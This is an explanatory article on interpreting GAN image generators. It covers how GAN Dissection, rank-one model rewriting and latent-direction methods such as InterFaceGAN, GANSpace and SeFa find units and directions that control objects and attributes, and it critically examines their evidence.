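# Interpretability of GAN image models and the automatic discovery of visual concepts

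## How a GAN makes an image and what there is to explain

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that together learn to produce images like those in a training set. The generator turns a short list of random numbers, the latent vector, into an image. The discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training set rather than the generator. Researchers at the Université de Montréal introduced the design in 2014, and for several years GANs produced some of the most realistic synthetic photographs available. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many steps, have since replaced GANs in most image generation.

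Interpretability research tries to find out which parts of a network or its input produce which parts of its output. GANs attracted this research early because they output images, so researchers can change a number inside the generator and see the effect. Much of the work tries to discover visual concepts automatically. A visual concept is an object, part or attribute that people can recognise and name in an image, such as a window, an ear or grey hair.

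### The contest between the two networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, liken the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police who try to detect the fake money. The mathematical version is a game over a single quantity V, which the discriminator's training pushes up and the generator's training pushes down:

$$\min_G \max_D\; V, \qquad V = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big], \qquad x \sim p_{\text{data}},\;\; z \sim p_z$$

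x is an image, and p_data is the distribution from which the training images come. The latent vector z comes from p_z, a distribution the designer chooses in advance, usually Gaussian or uniform. G(z) is the image that the generator makes from z. D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real, and 𝔼 means an average over many draws. The average of log D(x) is high when the discriminator gives real images probabilities near 1, and the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) is high when it gives generated images probabilities near 0. If it gave every real image exactly 1 and every generated image exactly 0, V would reach its maximum of zero. Only the term with G(z) depends on the generator, so the generator can lower V only by producing images that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real.

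For any fixed generator, Goodfellow and colleagues derive the best possible discriminator:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where p_g is the distribution of generated images. An image three times as likely under the real distribution as under the generated one gets 0.75. If the two distributions coincide, every image gets one half and V equals −log 4, about −1.39. No generator can do better than that against the best discriminator.

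The proof assumes that the generator can represent any distribution. Real training adjusts the weights of a particular network, and the 2014 paper acknowledges that its proofs do not apply there. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that with neural networks the game is nonconvex in one network's weights and nonconcave in the other's, so the classical conditions for global convergence still fail. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) does prove convergence to a local equilibrium, where neither network can improve by making a small change to its own weights. The proof requires a separate learning rate for each network. It also requires gradients that vary smoothly, which excludes networks built on ReLU, the common activation function that sets negative values to zero.

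In practice the two networks take turns. The Montréal group used one discriminator step for each generator step and also changed the generator's goal. Early in training, the generated images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. This is where log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat, so the generator gets hardly any gradient. Training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead leads to the same fixed point but gives a much stronger gradient at the start. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the minimax form as mostly of interest for theoretical analysis.

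The most important property of V for interpretability is that it specifies very little. It scores finished images and has no term for objects, attributes, or the effect a given latent number should have. The generator does not receive the training images, since its weights change only through gradients that pass back through the discriminator. If some part of a plain GAN's generator turns out to draw only windows, that specialization is a by-product of training for realism.

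### From random numbers to pixels

*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) introduced DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN that is simple enough to follow from end to end. Its generator starts with 100 random numbers. A matrix multiplication turns them into a much larger set of numbers, which the network arranges as a stack of 4 × 4 grids called feature maps. The next layer applies filters, which are small blocks of weights, to this stack. Each filter moves across all the feature maps and takes a weighted sum at each position, and these sums form one new feature map. Four such layers, each doubling the width and height, bring the grid from 4 × 4 to 64 × 64. The last layer produces only three maps, for red, green and blue.

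A unit is one channel of a layer, produced by one filter. *Interpreting Generative Adversarial Networks for Interactive Image Generation* (Zhou, 2021) uses the word in this sense. The unit's feature map shows where in the image it is active. In DCGAN's generator, every layer except the last sets negative sums to zero, so the map is blank wherever the unit contributes nothing. A researcher can enlarge the map, lay it over the finished picture and check whether the active region falls on a particular object, such as a bed.

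Latent numbers can't be checked this way because they have no position. The grid exists only after the first multiplication, and each latent number feeds into every position in it. A latent number therefore doesn't act at a particular place, as a unit does, and can be studied only by how the picture changes when its value changes.

### StyleGAN and its three spaces

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, an NVIDIA generator that changed how the random numbers enter. In DCGAN they enter once, at the bottom. StyleGAN's image-drawing layers instead start from a learned 4 × 4 grid that is the same for every picture, and the random numbers affect the picture only by adjusting the layers above the grid.

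The path has two stages before any drawing begins. A mapping network of eight layers turns the random vector z, which has 512 numbers, into a second vector w, also of 512. The space of these intermediate vectors is W space. Then, for each drawing layer separately, a learned linear transformation plus a constant turns w into "styles", which set how strongly each feature map counts. The original StyleGAN first normalises each map to mean zero and variance one, then multiplies it by one style value and adds another. StyleGAN2, the revision that Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, presented, keeps only the multiplication and builds it into the filter weights:

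$$w'_{ijk} = s_i \cdot w_{ijk}$$

In this formula, w_ijk is the filter weight (unrelated to the vector w) that links input map i to output map j at position k within the filter, and s_i is the scale for map i. Raising s_i increases map i's contribution relative to the other input maps, and setting it to zero removes the map from that convolution. A further step rescales the weights to keep the output at a standard size.

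Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, call the space of all these scales StyleSpace. For a generator of 1024 × 1024 images it has 9,088 dimensions, of which 6,048 act on feature maps and 3,040 on the layers that convert feature maps to colour. Changing one scale can affect only a small part of the image, even though the scale multiplies a whole feature map. A map that is close to zero everywhere except at the ear stays close to zero outside the ear after scaling, and Wu and colleagues found single channels that visibly change only the ear. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) is therefore wrong to infer from this multiplication that any change of style shows up across the entire image.

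The designers expected the intermediate space W to be disentangled, meaning that changing one component of a representation changes only one aspect of the image. Their argument starts from gaps in the training data. Suppose faces vary in masculinity and hair length, and the training set has no long-haired men. A good generator must then never draw one. The distribution of z is fixed in advance and has no gap for the missing combination, so the mapping from z to images has to curve to exclude it. A straight step in z that lengthens the hair may then also change the face. In W, the mapping network determines the distribution, so it can leave the region for long-haired men empty and let each factor vary along a straight line.

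This shows that W can be disentangled, but it is a further assumption that training will disentangle it. Karras and colleagues acknowledge this, and suppose that training favors disentanglement because realistic images should be easier to generate from a disentangled representation. To test this, they generated faces, had classifiers label them for 40 attributes, and measured how much uncertainty about each label remains once you know which side of a flat boundary in latent space the face lies on. The score is 1 if no uncertainty remains and higher otherwise. A traditional generator scored 10.78 in its input space, and StyleGAN scored 3.79 in W. When they added a mapping network in front of the traditional generator, it scored 6.52 in its W space, while the score in its input space rose to 170.29, so a good part of the benefit comes from having an intermediate space at all. By another of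 their measurements, W became slightly more entangled late in training while image quality kept slowly improving, which fits their assumption less well.

Wu and colleagues compared all three spaces of StyleGAN2 in 2020. They sampled 500,000 latent vectors, labelled the resulting faces with 40 attribute classifiers and kept the 31 attributes that occurred often enough. They scored each space on disentanglement, which is high if each dimension captures at most one attribute, and on completeness, which is high if at most one dimension controls each attribute. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

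| Space | Dimensions | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random input (Z) | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| W space | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| StyleSpace | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The ranking supports the designers, and it places the per-channel scales above W. But it rests on a fixed list of attributes, so a channel that changes the smile together with something nobody has built a classifier for still counts as clean. *Towards Disentangling Latent Space for Unsupervised Semantic Face Editing* (2020) argues that StyleGAN2's rescaling of filter weights may hinder the separation of attributes, and proposes a decomposition that ties each style value to its own feature matrix.

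### Measuring image quality

Anyone who changes a generator to make it more readable also has to show that its images have not become worse. The usual figure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced. One passes real and generated images through Inception, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, records its internal features, and compares the two clouds of features by their means m and covariance matrices C:

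$$\text{FID} = \lVert m_r - m_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C_r + C_g - 2(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower distance is better. When Heusel's group damaged images with blur, noise, black rectangles or swirls, the distance rose steadily with the amount of damage. On FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs, the NVIDIA researchers reported a distance of 8.04 for their previous generator, 4.40 for StyleGAN in 2018 and 2.84 for StyleGAN2 in 2019.

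A known weakness of FID is that it relies on a kind of classifier that responds more to texture than to shape. The StyleGAN2 paper by Karras and colleagues shows generators with identical FID whose images differ markedly in quality. FID also doesn't measure whether anything inside the generator is interpretable.

### Three readings of one claim

People usually ask which input features drive the output when they study classifiers, which take a photograph whose every pixel shows part of something. A GAN's generator instead takes random numbers, which don't stand for anything before training. The claim that GANs make it easier to see which input features drive outputs therefore has no definite meaning until the features and outputs are specified.

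Wu and colleagues write that style-based design "enables discovering a variety of interpretable generator controls after training the generator". They contrast this with generators that need annotated training data, not with other kinds of network. Karras and colleagues open the StyleGAN paper by complaining that generators "continue to operate as black boxes".

**Latent coordinates.** One way to explain a GAN is to find which numbers in the latent vector, or which combinations of them, change which property of the image. The search space is small, with 512 numbers compared with more than three million colour values in a 1024 × 1024 image. In 2015, Radford and colleagues found that they could add and subtract latent vectors to get images that combined the corresponding concepts. The results were consistent when they averaged the vectors of three example images per concept, but unstable when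 they used only one. Each concept corresponds to a direction through all of their model's 100 latent numbers, and a single number need not correspond to any concept.

**Internal units.** The question here is which units draw which object. The DCGAN paper also includes an early test of this. It fits a simple statistical model to predict from a layer's activations whether a position lies on a window, using 52 boxes drawn by hand around windows in 150 generated bedrooms. It then removes all 200 feature maps with positive weights in that model and generates new bedrooms. Most of the windows are gone, replaced by other objects. The paper concludes that "specific filters have learned to draw specific objects". The experiment supports the weaker claim that a group of 200 maps is needed to draw windows. It doesn't show whether any one of them is specific to windows or what else the group does.

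The network to explain can also be a classifier separate from the GAN, such as one that scores faces as young or old. Its input features are the visible attributes of the face, its output is the score, and the generator supplies altered faces. A counterfactual image is a version of an image with some attribute changed to show how the classifier's output would change. If two pictures differ only in the glasses and get very different scores, the glasses caused the difference. The StylEx method applies this idea in StyleSpace.

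For a real photograph this requires an extra component, because a GAN can turn a latent vector into an image but not the reverse. An encoder is a network that finds the latent vector from which the generator can approximately rebuild a given image. Wu and colleagues first fitted latent codes to photographs by direct optimisation. Reconstructions were closest in StyleSpace and least close in W, but edits looked most natural in W and least natural in StyleSpace. Wu and colleagues chose an encoder followed by a short optimisation.

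Generator and classifier can also swap roles. Zhou describes a step called counterfactual verification, which tests whether a latent direction n really controls an attribute such as lighting. One adds n to each of K latent vectors, generates the images again, and has an attribute classifier F score them before and after:

$$\Delta a = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\left(F(G(z_k + n)) - F(G(z_k)),\, 0\right)$$

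Here the classifier is used to study the generator, whereas explaining a classifier means taking the generator's edits as given. Errors in one use can carry over to the other, because a faulty classifier can make a bad direction look valid, and that direction can then give a misleading explanation of another classifier. The formula also counts decreases as zero, so a direction that raises the score in half the images and lowers it in the other half still gets credit.

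Evidence that a GAN is interpretable in one sense does not show that it is interpretable in the others. A latent direction may change a smile without altering the rest of the face, even though dozens of units help draw the smile. A generator whose units people cannot interpret may still produce excellent counterfactual images.

A generator can help show which property of an image affects a classifier's score, while the older tool, the saliency map, shows only where the most influential pixels are. The simplest saliency map computes how much the score would change for a tiny change in each pixel and displays the result as a heat map. If a face classifier's map lights up at the ear, the cause could be the ear's shape, an earring, or the absence of hair over the ear, and the heat map might look the same in each case. StyleGAN2's face generator has separate channels for these three properties,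 so one can vary them one at a time and see how the score changes. However, a saliency map needs only the classifier and the original photograph, while an edited (counterfactual) image depends on an encoder that reproduces the face and a generator that changes only the intended property, such as the earring.

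## The case that single units stand for objects: GAN Dissection

Units in a classifier can respond to objects in a photograph, but a generator's units are active before the image exists. If one of them is active exactly where a tree later appears, it may help to draw the tree. The training images have no object labels, so a generator with such units must have learned them without supervision.

The window experiment by Radford and colleagues was early evidence for such units. Doors or mirrors replaced some windows, but the rooms kept their overall layout, so the researchers inferred that the generator represents the scene separately from the objects in it. However, image quality fell, and they didn't remove a random set of 200 maps for comparison, so some of the change could come from how many maps they removed rather than which ones.

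In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues replaced the hand-drawn boxes with automatic labels and typically removed 20 units instead of 200. They studied versions of Progressive GAN, the NVIDIA generator that preceded StyleGAN, trained on different kinds of scene from LSUN, a large photograph collection.

### Matching units with objects

The method automates the comparison of each unit's enlarged feature map with the finished image. A segmentation network, which assigns labels to pixels, marks where the trees are. In the enlarged map, the researchers keep only the positions where the activation exceeds a threshold. They then compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the two masks share divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

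$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\lvert (r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\rvert}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\lvert (r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\rvert}$$

Here r_u↑ is the enlarged map of unit u, t_u,c is the threshold, s_c(x) is the mask of concept c in image x, and the bars count pixels. If the unit's mask covers 40 pixels, trees cover 50, and 30 pixels belong to both, the two masks together cover 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 pixels, so the IoU is 30/60 = 0.5. The full calculation averages the intersection and union counts over many images before dividing. The threshold is the level at which the unit's mask carries the most information about the concept, relative to the total uncertainty in the two masks. Each unit gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU.

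In one layer of a dining-room generator, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. In one layer of a living-room generator, 65 of 512 matched sofas. The kitchen generator had units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and the conference-room generator had separate units for a person's head and body.

One table unit reached an IoU of 0.34, which for two masks of equal size means they share about half their area. The tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewing angle, so the unit doesn't just track one pixel pattern. However, when the researchers counted matching units across scene types, they accepted any IoU above 0.05 if pixel accuracy was above 0.75. Two masks of equal size reach an IoU of 0.05 when they share less than a tenth of their area. The accuracy condition adds little for small objects, because a mask that misses the object entirely is still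 correct for most of the image.

Most units that match objects are in the middle layers of the generator. In a living-room model with 14 internal convolutional layers, units in the first layer matched almost nothing, apart from two that were biased towards the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units that matched objects and their parts, and units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) later compared a kitchen generator with a scene classifier. Object units were most common in the last convolutional layer of the classifier, but in the generator they peaked at layer 5 of 15, where 41 units matched parts of objects and 19 matched whole objects.

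The 2018 experiments also found more matching units later in training and in versions of Progressive GAN that produced better images. Giving the discriminator statistics about a whole batch of images increased the variety of matched concepts by more than 40%. These results suggest that object units help the generator make realistic scenes. But part of the increase could come from the segmentation network, because it makes more mistakes on unrealistic images.

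To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the image regions that most strongly activated each of the 512 units in a living-room layer and collected 3,728 short descriptions. For 201 units, at least half the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method gave 154 of these units a confident label, and most raters judged 149 of those labels accurate. In one of the five failures, people saw mostly sofas in the 20 images that activated the unit most, while the automatic method found mostly ceilings across 1,000 images. The automatic labels are usually right, but people didn't agree on a word for the other 311 units, about 61% of the layer.

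### Switching units on and off

A unit can overlap with trees without causing them to appear. It might, for example, only adjust the brightness of whatever is there. To test for causation, the researchers force a set of units U to zero, which is ablation, or to a high constant k, which they call insertion. The constant is each unit's average activation at places where the object appears. They then measure the average causal effect, the difference in how much of the object the segmentation network finds:

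$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

Here x_i is the image after insertion, x_a is the image after ablation, and P is the set of positions where the researchers intervene. If trees cover 0.40 of the image area after insertion and 0.05 after ablation, the effect is 0.35. To make rare and common objects comparable, the researchers divide the effect by the share of the area that the object covers in untouched images. If that share is 0.20, the result is 0.35/0.20 = 1.75, of which added trees account for 1.00 and removed trees for 0.75. Removal can contribute at most 1, so a very high value must come mostly from insertion.

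Objects tend to depend on several units, so the researchers need to find a set. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, far too many to test. They instead give each unit a strength α between 0 and 1. Partial ablation multiplies the unit's activation by 1 − α, and partial insertion moves it towards k by the fraction α. Because the strengths are continuous, gradient descent can adjust all 512 together to minimise

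$$-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$$

The first term falls as the causal effect grows, and the second rises with the strengths. The second term pushes the strengths of units that contribute little towards zero, and λ sets the balance between the terms. The search starts from the IoU scores and concentrates on places where the object is present or could appear. The researchers then keep the 20 units with the highest strengths. They report that in church scenes, ranking units this way removes trees more effectively than ranking them by IoU.

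In conference rooms, ablating 20 units removed most of the pixels of people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared, and windows were similarly hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty depends on how optional an object is in the training photographs, since a conference room has to have chairs, but they didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that more than 20 units draw these objects, since 31 units matched tables in a single layer of the dining-room model.

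In the 2020 follow-up, Bau and colleagues ablated the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees in a church generator. Across 10,000 images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them. They regard this as strong evidence that the generator computes parts of the scene that don't appear in the final image. But the images would look much the same if the later layers filled the gap with something that suited the rest of the building.

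### Doors that fail to appear

The result of inserting an object depends heavily on the surroundings. In the 2018 study, the researchers set 20 door units to the same fixed values at different positions in church scenes. On buildings, a door usually appeared in plausible places, such as on bricks or where there was already a window, but no door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The door's size, orientation and material matched the wall.

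Bau and colleagues followed the change through the later layers. It grew until layer 12, and its effect on the last feature layer was smaller near trees and sky than near buildings. Something in the later layers therefore suppresses doors in implausible places, but the researchers say they can't yet explain how. So a "door unit" contributes to doors in suitable places, but its activation alone doesn't determine whether a door appears.

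### Units that draw defects

Some units produce artifacts, which are visible defects in the image. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that most strongly activated each unit in one layer and picked out 20 artifact units, which took about ten minutes. Ablating them lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired image to the original in 72.4% of comparisons, and preferred the image with random units ablated in 49.9%.

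Both FID values come from 10,000 images selected because they strongly activated the artifact units. The values show that the repair works on bad images, but ordinary images from the same generator would probably improve less. The paper's claim that this change "beats state-of-the-art GANs models" doesn't follow from these numbers, because researchers normally compute FID on unselected images.

The researchers also chose units automatically. They generated 200,000 images and, for each unit, computed the FID of the 10,000 images that activated it most. The 20 units with the worst scores included only half of the hand-picked ones, but ablating these 20 lowered the FID almost as much, to 27.6. So no single set of units is responsible for the defects.

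This procedure still requires real photographs and the Inception network. The later *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021) uses a trained classifier to find the defective regions. In *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units* (2021), Jeong, Han and Choi locate artifacts using only the generator. They study neurons, which are single positions in a unit's feature map. They noticed that neurons in defective regions are often active only for a narrow range of latent vectors, while neurons in normal regions stay active over a wide range.

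To measure this, Jeong and colleagues change one latent number at a time, in both directions, until the neuron's activation reaches zero or the search reaches its limit. They then fit a parabola through the two end points and the starting point. Suppose the activation starts at 6. If it falls to zero after a change of 2 in either direction, the parabola's squared term has a coefficient of −1.5. If it takes a change of 10, the coefficient is only −0.06. They average the coefficients over all latent numbers, then combine the averages for a layer's neurons into a score for the whole image, where a high score suggests a defective image.

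They scored 10,000 images from each of seven generators for flaws, then compared the 1,000 highest-scoring images with the 1,000 lowest-scoring on realism, a measure of how close an image's features are to those of real photographs. For Progressive GAN's faces, the high-scoring images, which the method rated most flawed, had a realism of 1.011, and the low-scoring images had 1.132. The method failed on StyleGAN2's horses, where the low-scoring images were slightly less realistic than the high-scoring ones.

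Repairing artifacts was less reliable than detecting them. When Jeong and colleagues suppressed 100 suspect units, realism rose for five of the seven generators, though only from 1.053 to 1.054 for horses. It fell for Progressive GAN's bedrooms, from 1.017 to 1.002, and for its churches, from 1.012 to 1.000. The researchers suggest that severe artifacts may need a more sophisticated method than ablation.

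### What the segmentation network can recognise

GAN Dissection needs labels to name the generator's units, although the generator forms them without labels. Zhou, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, classes the method as supervised and lists a larger dictionary of annotations as an open problem. The segmentation network could recognise 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. In the living-room layer, people agreed on a word for 47 units that got no confident automatic label. One of these was active on the white letterbox bars in some images, which the network had no category for.

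The network also makes mistakes with concepts it was trained to label. In distorted bedroom images from another generator, it labelled regions as sky, ground and buildings. Bau and colleagues reduced these errors by leaving out units whose most activating images had an FID of 55 or more. The 2020 follow-up reports the network's average IoU as 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A low IoU for a unit may therefore reflect a segmentation error rather than a poor match between the unit and the concept. The causal tests use the same network, so they count a tree as removed if ablation leaves it too distorted for the network to recognise.

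IoU scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable. The 2018 paper fits a threshold to each pair of unit and concept, while the 2020 paper sets each unit's threshold so that its mask covers 1% of all pixels. With the 2020 method, if windows cover 5% of the pixels, a unit whose whole mask lies on windows scores only 0.01/0.05 = 0.2.

### How many units make an object

Bau and colleagues used the peak activation of unit 314, which matches windows, to predict whether an image from their 2020 kitchen generator contains a large window. The prediction was right 78.2% of the time on a sample in which half the images had a large window. But the generator often drew large windows while unit 314 was inactive, so other units must be able to draw them too.

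The causal evidence for objects comes mostly from sets of 20 units, so the role of any single unit remains in doubt, as it did with the 200 window maps. Single units often indicate where an object will be, but producing the object usually takes several. Some researchers have since trained generators so that each unit produces one part, while others have stopped looking for concepts in separate units.

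Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, look for concepts in combinations of units. They treat a convolutional layer as a memory that links keys to values. A key k is the list of all units' activations at one position, for example 512 numbers. The layer's weights W turn it into a value v ≈ Wk, a small pattern of activations in the layer's output. Positions that show similar things, such as the tops of towers, have similar keys.

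If the keys all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a single matrix can store every pair exactly:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{T}$$

Multiplying this matrix by one key cancels every term except that key's own value. Real keys aren't at right angles, so changing one link can disturb others. To give a key k* a new value with as little disturbance as possible, the researchers solve a least-squares problem. Its solution is

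$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$$

where W_0 holds the old weights, C records how the units' activations vary together, and Λ is a vector that produces the new value. This is a rank-one edit, meaning that every row of weights changes by a multiple of the same vector, C⁻¹k*. That vector can involve all the units at once.

They compared this edit with unit ablation on a StyleGAN2 church generator that sometimes adds watermarks like those on stock photographs. For the ablation, they marked the text in ten images and found the 60 units that correlated with it most. They then counted visible watermarks in 1,000 images:

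| Change to the generator | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| Ablate 30 units | 0 | 6 |
| Ablate 60 units | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one edit | 0 | 0 |

Ablating 60 units also began to alter the rest of the picture, while the rank-one edit changed little else. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers optimised the edit and used an image already cleaned by the 30-unit ablation as its target. Still, a change along one direction removed watermarks that ablating 60 whole units had left, which suggests that the generator's watermarks don't come from only a few units.

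The same method can replace objects and change relationships between them. In the church generator, a rank-one edit turned 92% of dome pixels into spires, compared with 41% when the researchers retrained all the weights. In a kitchen generator, adding windows to a wall normally makes shiny tabletops reflect more light. After Bau and colleagues changed one direction in one layer, adding windows made the reflections dimmer.

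*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applied rank-one editing to image classifiers, for example to help them recognise vehicles with wooden wheels. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) still builds on that work. Some researchers now also define units more broadly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts any function that gives a single number for each input as a unit, including a direction across many neurons or a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary. By that definition, a direction that represents watermarks is a unit, even if it involves all 512 channels of a layer.

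## The case that directions in the latent space stand for attributes

The direction that removes watermarks runs through the activations of one convolutional layer. Many researchers look for directions earlier, in the latent vector. They claim that for an attribute such as age there is a fixed vector n, a direction, that changes the age of any generated face and leaves the rest of it alone:

$$\text{edited image} = G(z + \alpha n)$$

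α sets the strength of the edit, and a negative α reverses it. Researchers first found such directions using labelled images. Later methods work without labels, so they can also find attributes that nobody thought to label.

### Directions from labelled faces

Radford and colleagues took the idea from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector whose nearest neighbour is "queen". They tried the same arithmetic on DCGAN's latent vectors for faces. "Man with glasses" minus "man without glasses" plus "woman without glasses" produced a woman with glasses, an example that *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) explains in detail. The subtraction gives a direction for glasses. But a person has to choose the example faces, and a few successes don't show how often the arithmetic works.

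Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, tested the idea on hundreds of thousands of faces. Their method, InterFaceGAN, needs a label for each generated face, such as "smiling" or "not smiling". It then looks for a flat boundary in the latent space with the smiling faces on one side and the others on the other side. The direction n is the vector of length 1 at right angles to this boundary. For Progressive GAN, the boundaries put this share of faces on the correct side:

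| Attribute | Clear cases | All faces |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% |
| Glasses | 95.6% | 80.1% |

The clear cases are 6,000 faces with high-confidence attribute scores. The last column covers 480,000 random faces. Some errors in that column may come from the labels rather than the boundary, because even a middle-aged face must be labeled young or old.

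Two directions can overlap, so that an edit for one attribute also changes the other. Suppose the directions for age and glasses are n₁ = (1, 0) and n₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Their product n₁ᵀn₂ is 0.6, so a step along n₁ also moves the face towards glasses. InterFaceGAN subtracts the shared part:

$$n_1 - (n_1^T n_2)\,n_2 = (1, 0) - 0.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$$

This new direction is perpendicular to n₂, so a step along it doesn't change the face's distance from the glasses boundary. Glasses may still appear, because that boundary misclassifies about a fifth of the faces.

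The size of the step matters too. A random latent vector has less than a one in a million chance of lying more than 5 units from a given boundary. When Shen and colleagues moved the latent vectors of faces beyond that distance, the resulting faces no longer looked like the original person.

### GANSpace: where the latent vectors spread most

*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) finds directions without labels by using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which a cloud of points spreads most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on.

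This would be useless on StyleGAN's random input, because that cloud spreads equally in every direction. The mapping network distorts the cloud, so the researchers apply PCA in W space. They draw a million random vectors z, compute the vector w for each and find the principal components, which form the columns of a matrix V. To edit an image, they change its vector to

$$w' = w + Vx$$

where x has one entry per component. All entries start at zero, and each one works like a slider. The whole computation takes about two minutes on a good desktop computer.

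BigGAN, a generator that also takes a class label such as "husky", has no W space. For this model, Härkönen and colleagues apply PCA to the first layer's activations, then use linear regression to find the latent direction that best matches each component.

In the generators examined, only the first 20 or so components caused large changes in viewpoint or layout. With StyleGAN2's cats, randomising the first eight components changed the pose and camera angle but roughly preserved the cat's appearance. Randomising eight arbitrary directions changed almost nothing, so the components capture variation that arbitrary directions don't.

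A direction with a large spread can still mix attributes. In the face generator, the second component turns the head and also changes the apparent gender. StyleGAN allows a partial remedy because each layer can receive its own copy of w. Changing only the copies for the first three layers produced a purer head rotation.

Other attributes remained mixed after this treatment. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, while a family car appeared in woods or on city streets. Härkönen and colleagues suggest this reflects the typical backgrounds of car advertisements. If so, PCA has correctly found a pattern in the training photographs, but the pattern combines more than one attribute.

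The researchers compared their directions by eye with those from InterFaceGAN and another supervised method. Some edits looked nearly the same, and others mixed in more unrelated changes. Because the researchers had searched by hand for the matching components, the comparison shows that these edits exist among the components, but not that PCA identifies them.

### SeFa: what the first weights amplify

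Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, don't generate any samples. Their method, SeFa, uses only the generator's weights. The first step in many generators multiplies the latent vector by a matrix A and adds a constant vector b. If one moves z by αn, the output of this step changes as follows:

$$A(z + \alpha n) + b = (Az + b) + \alpha A n$$

The change αAn is the same for every image. If An is zero, the edit does nothing. Shen and Zhou therefore look for the directions of length 1 that make An as long as possible. Setting the derivative of ‖An‖² − λ(nᵀn − 1) to zero gives

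$$A^T A\, n = \lambda n$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA, which are the vectors that this matrix stretches without turning. The eigenvalue λ is the stretching factor and equals ‖An‖², so the largest eigenvalue belongs to the direction with the largest effect.

A small example has two latent numbers:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^T A = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

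Multiplying AᵀA by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so the eigenvalues are 9 and 1. A latent step of length 1 changes the layer's output by √9 = 3 along (1, 1) but by only 1 along (1, −1), so SeFa ranks (1, 1) first.

In StyleGAN, A is the matrix that turns w into style values, and researchers can stack the matrices of several layers into one. The calculation takes less than a second. *OptGAN* (2022) argues that SeFa amounts to PCA on the weights, whereas GANSpace applies PCA to latent vectors. Both methods rank directions by size, but a large numerical change may not be one that people would name.

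Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN on Progressive GAN's faces. They moved 2,000 faces along each direction and used an attribute predictor to measure how much the intended attribute changed:

| Intended attribute | InterFaceGAN (with labels) | SeFa (without labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Age | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Glasses | 0.24 | 0.09 |

SeFa nearly matches the supervised method, InterFaceGAN, on pose and gender but fails on glasses. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses change too little of the image to rank highly. The direction they list for glasses has the same scores as their gender direction, so it is probably the same direction listed twice. Labels don't fully solve the problem, since InterFaceGAN's glasses direction changes the gender score by 0.37, more than it changes the glasses score.

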